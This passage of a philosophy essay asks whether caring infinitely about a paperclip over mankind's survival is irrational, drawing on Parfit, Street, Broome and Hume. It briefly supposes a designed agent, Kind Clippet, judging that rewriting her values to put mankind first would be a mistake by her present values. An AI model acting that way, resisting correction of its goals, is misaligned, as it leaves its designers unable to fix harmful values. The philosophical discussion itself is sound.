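Since nobody is like this, Parfit compares the man with slightly less strange people who also draw arbitrary lines between equally bad things. Many of us care less about pain the further in the future it is. That may be a mistake, but at least our concern shrinks in proportion to the distance. Parfit imagines someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything afterwards. This person would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. It is hard to see why pain should matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52. Many people also care more about their own community than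 about strangers, but Parfit's "Within-a-Mile" altruist gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile away and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further on.

The blog post *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) tries to turn this into a complaint about coherence. It argues that the man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike, so a more coherent set of desires would count Tuesdays like other days. A follower of Hume could accept this argument if it worked. But Podgorski replies to a similar argument that preferences without reasons are inconsistent only if their contents conflict, and that seems right. The man can satisfy both his concern for Wednesdays and his indifference to Tuesdays, even though he has no justification for treating the days differently.

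Podgorski also shows that the argument has to rest on a strong principle, that a rational agent ignores differences that give her no reason for a preference. The fact that a pain's date is external to the pain isn't enough, because who feels the pain is external too, and a mother may rationally care more about her own child's pain than about a stranger's. You can reject the principle by denying that there are reasons for basic desires, or by holding that a desire without a reason is permissible as long as nothing counts against it. You can also accept the principle and say that desires create their own reasons. If it is good for people to get what they want, then somebody who wants his pain on a Tuesday has a reason to prefer it then. Each of these positions has many defenders.

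### Is a paperclip like a Tuesday?

Even if Parfit is right about the Tuesday man, Kind Clippet doesn't make quite the same mistake. A paperclip and the survival of mankind are not alike, so she isn't treating two equally good things differently. She would be drawing an arbitrary line of Parfit's kind if she cared infinitely about the paperclip on her desk and not at all about an identical one in the drawer, but her inventor said only that she wants to have a paperclip.

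A paperclip is also worth wanting in some respect, since it holds paper together. Parfit is tolerant of odd desires, too. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because she likes the idea, and he calls this desire "an excellent whim". He thinks the likes and dislikes involved in physical pleasure and pain, such as those about cold showers or the sound of squeaking chalk, can't be irrational. If Clippet loved the feel of a paperclip in her hand, he would not call that irrational.

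The remaining question is whether Kind Clippet's concern for her paperclip is out of proportion. *Rationality and Reasons* (Parfit 2001) contrasts theories on which all practical reasons come from our desires with theories on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. On the desire-based theories, a stronger desire usually means a stronger reason, so Kind Clippet has more reason to protect her paperclip than to save mankind. On the value-based theories, the strength of a reason depends on how good the result would be, so she acts on a slight reason to get a paperclip over an enormous reason to save mankind.

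She might add that losing the paperclip would make her miserable. Parfit accepts that distress at an unfulfilled desire can give us a reason to fulfil it. But this reason comes from the distress, and one person's misery is minor compared with the death of everyone. Her infinite utility doesn't imply infinite misery, because utility in the standard theory doesn't measure feelings.

So the value-based theories imply that Kind Clippet is irrational because of how she ranks the paperclip against mankind. It is less clear whether they imply the same about Clippet, who cares only about her paperclip. Parfit says that having no concern for other people, "though deplorable, may not be irrational", and leaves open whether rationality requires us to care about their needs. If it does, Clippet is irrational because she lacks concern for mankind, and she would still be irrational if she cared only about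 something grander than a paperclip but still lacked that concern.

### Imagining the eccentric in detail

Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. She thinks what an agent has reason to do depends on that agent's own evaluative point of view. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that the man seems obviously irrational only until we imagine him properly, and that we can imagine him in two ways.

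On one reading, his preferences change at midnight. All week he arranges for the pain to fall on Tuesday, but when Tuesday arrives he cares about it and tries to undo the arrangement. He then works against himself, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, which makes it harder to judge whether the preference itself is irrational.

On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street imagines an agent called Indy whose psychology follows a regular cycle, perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history. During periods that happen to coincide with Tuesdays, Indy feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Indy doesn't really suffer on those days, so it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations then.

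*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference follows a difference in how pain feels. To test whether he cares about the day itself, the post offers him a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday.
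- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. It doesn't show that the man is irrational, because it relies on our finding the Tuesday choice unreasonable, and someone who shares Street's view could accept that the choice seems strange but deny that it is a mistake.

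We can give Clippet the same test. Suppose she must choose between having a paperclip while believing she has none, and having no paperclip while believing she has one and enjoying all the delight this brings her. If she chooses the delight, she wanted happiness, which isn't trivial, and the paperclip was only her way of getting it. If she chooses the paperclip, she is the agent her inventor described, and the details don't make her easier to understand. On Street's general view, she still isn't making a mistake, because the paperclip is what matters from her own point of view and there is no other standpoint from which to correct her.

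### What Broome's argument can reach

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defines moderate Humeanism as the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. On this view, caring so much about a trivial thing is not irrational if the person's preferences are coherent. The philosopher John Broome argues against moderate Humeanism on the grounds that a Humean can't keep the demand for coherence without also judging whether some preferences are rational in themselves.

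The argument starts from the way Gustafsson's professor redescribed outcomes. He escaped the charge of circular preferences by distinguishing a post he had once given up from one he had always had. To rule out this move, we have to say that he *ought* to be indifferent between the two, which is the kind of requirement on the content of preferences that Humeans reject.

The same paper answers that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures everything relevant to the agent, and doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. The Humean can add that if the professor really does care whether he once gave the post up, his preferences aren't cyclic. If he doesn't care and has made up the distinction to escape criticism, he has misdescribed his own preferences, and we can say so without judging what is worth caring about. This reply seems fair, provided that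 preferences are mental states that he can misdescribe. A behaviourist, who has only the professor's choices to go on, would find it harder to use.

Even if Broome is right, his argument doesn't show that Kind Clippet is irrational. His rule restricts which differences can justify a preference, and having a paperclip rather than not having one is surely such a difference. If it weren't, Clippet's two outcomes would count as one, and she would have nothing to want. The rule doesn't limit how *strong* the preference may be. The complaint about Kind Clippet and the clerk is that they prefer the paperclip far too much, and to support it we need something like Parfit's claim that our concern should match what is worth achieving.

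### Aims she would give up

A more cautious critic might say that the paperclip is a foolish aim only if she would drop it after thinking carefully. Parfit calls one version of this view the Deliberative Theory. On this theory, we have most reason to do what would best achieve the aims we would have if we knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly, and were free from distorting influences. Podgorski mentions a similar proposal by the philosopher Donald Hubin, on which we can criticise desires that wouldn't survive some kind of reflection or therapy.

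This theory fits many real obsessions. A man who had neglected his children for his stamp collection might be horrified once he saw clearly what he had done, and the theory explains why his devotion to stamps was a mistake even on his own terms. But it does not imply that caring this much about a paperclip is always irrational. Kind Clippet's story involves no false belief, and we can stipulate that she has thought about mankind for years and still puts the paperclip first.

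The critic could insist that nobody thinking clearly would do that. Parfit replies that if the critic defines clear thinking to exclude such desires, he has already decided that they are irrational, and the deliberation adds nothing. If he is instead predicting what clear thinkers would want, he may be wrong. Even if he is right, a complete theory of rationality should still determine whether the desire would be irrational if somebody had it.

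Reflection might reveal an inconsistency in Kind Clippet's preferences that it wouldn't reveal in the clerk's. If she came to care about other things as well, she might find a chain of finite trade-offs linking the paperclip to mankind, which would contradict her infinite preference.

### Whoever wrote the utility function

The inventor objected to putting infinities into a utility function, which suggests that the stupid person is whoever puts them there. If an engineer who wants mankind to survive and her papers held together builds Kind Clippet, she has made something that will sacrifice mankind for the slightest improvement in how her papers are held together. Hume could call this a blunder without any theory of which aims are worthwhile, because she has chosen terrible means to her own ends.

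Kind Clippet herself has made no such blunder, and she can act sensibly even if she is badly designed. If she rewrote her values to put mankind first, she would probably lower her chance of having a paperclip, so by her present values the change would be a mistake.

An engineer who built the clerk would be foolish for the same reason, but the infinity can make her mistake harder to correct. Suppose she meant mankind's survival to matter more than the paperclip, but gave survival a utility of 1 and the paperclip a utility of 1,000. She could fix this by raising the utility of survival to a million. If she had instead put the paperclip first in a lexicographic pair, she would have to change the order, because no utility for survival, however large, would outweigh the paperclip.

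Nobody writes a person's utility function, but people can endorse or disown what they want. Parfit allows that a theory of rationality might give no weight to desires that somebody wishes she didn't have. A woman who wished she could stop caring about a paperclip, but couldn't, might deserve sympathy more than criticism. If she were proud of caring about it, calling her "stupid" would be a criticism of her endorsement. We would then have to say what was wrong with endorsing that desire, which returns us to the dispute between Hume and Parfit.

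### What the infinity adds

On Hume's view, neither Kind Clippet nor the clerk has an irrational aim. On a value-based view, both care far too much about a paperclip. So does someone who values it only twice as much as mankind's survival, because she already ranks the two in the wrong order. Valuing the paperclip even more makes the same fault worse.

On a value-based view, infinite preference isn't a fault in itself either. If salvation is infinitely better than earthly happiness, the pilgrim cares about it as much as she should, and an agent who gave it a very large finite value would care too little.

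Giving a paperclip infinite utility does change what Kind Clippet will do. An improvement of one in 10¹⁰² in the chance of a paperclip is worth 0.1 to the clerk, so she would rather save mankind, and Kind Clippet would not. Anyone who thinks it wrong to let mankind die for a paperclip will object to Kind Clippet's choice, but the same objection applies to the choices both agents make. The only new objection to Kind Clippet is that she violates continuity. The pilgrim violates it too, so violating continuity can't be what makes it foolish to care so much about a paperclip.
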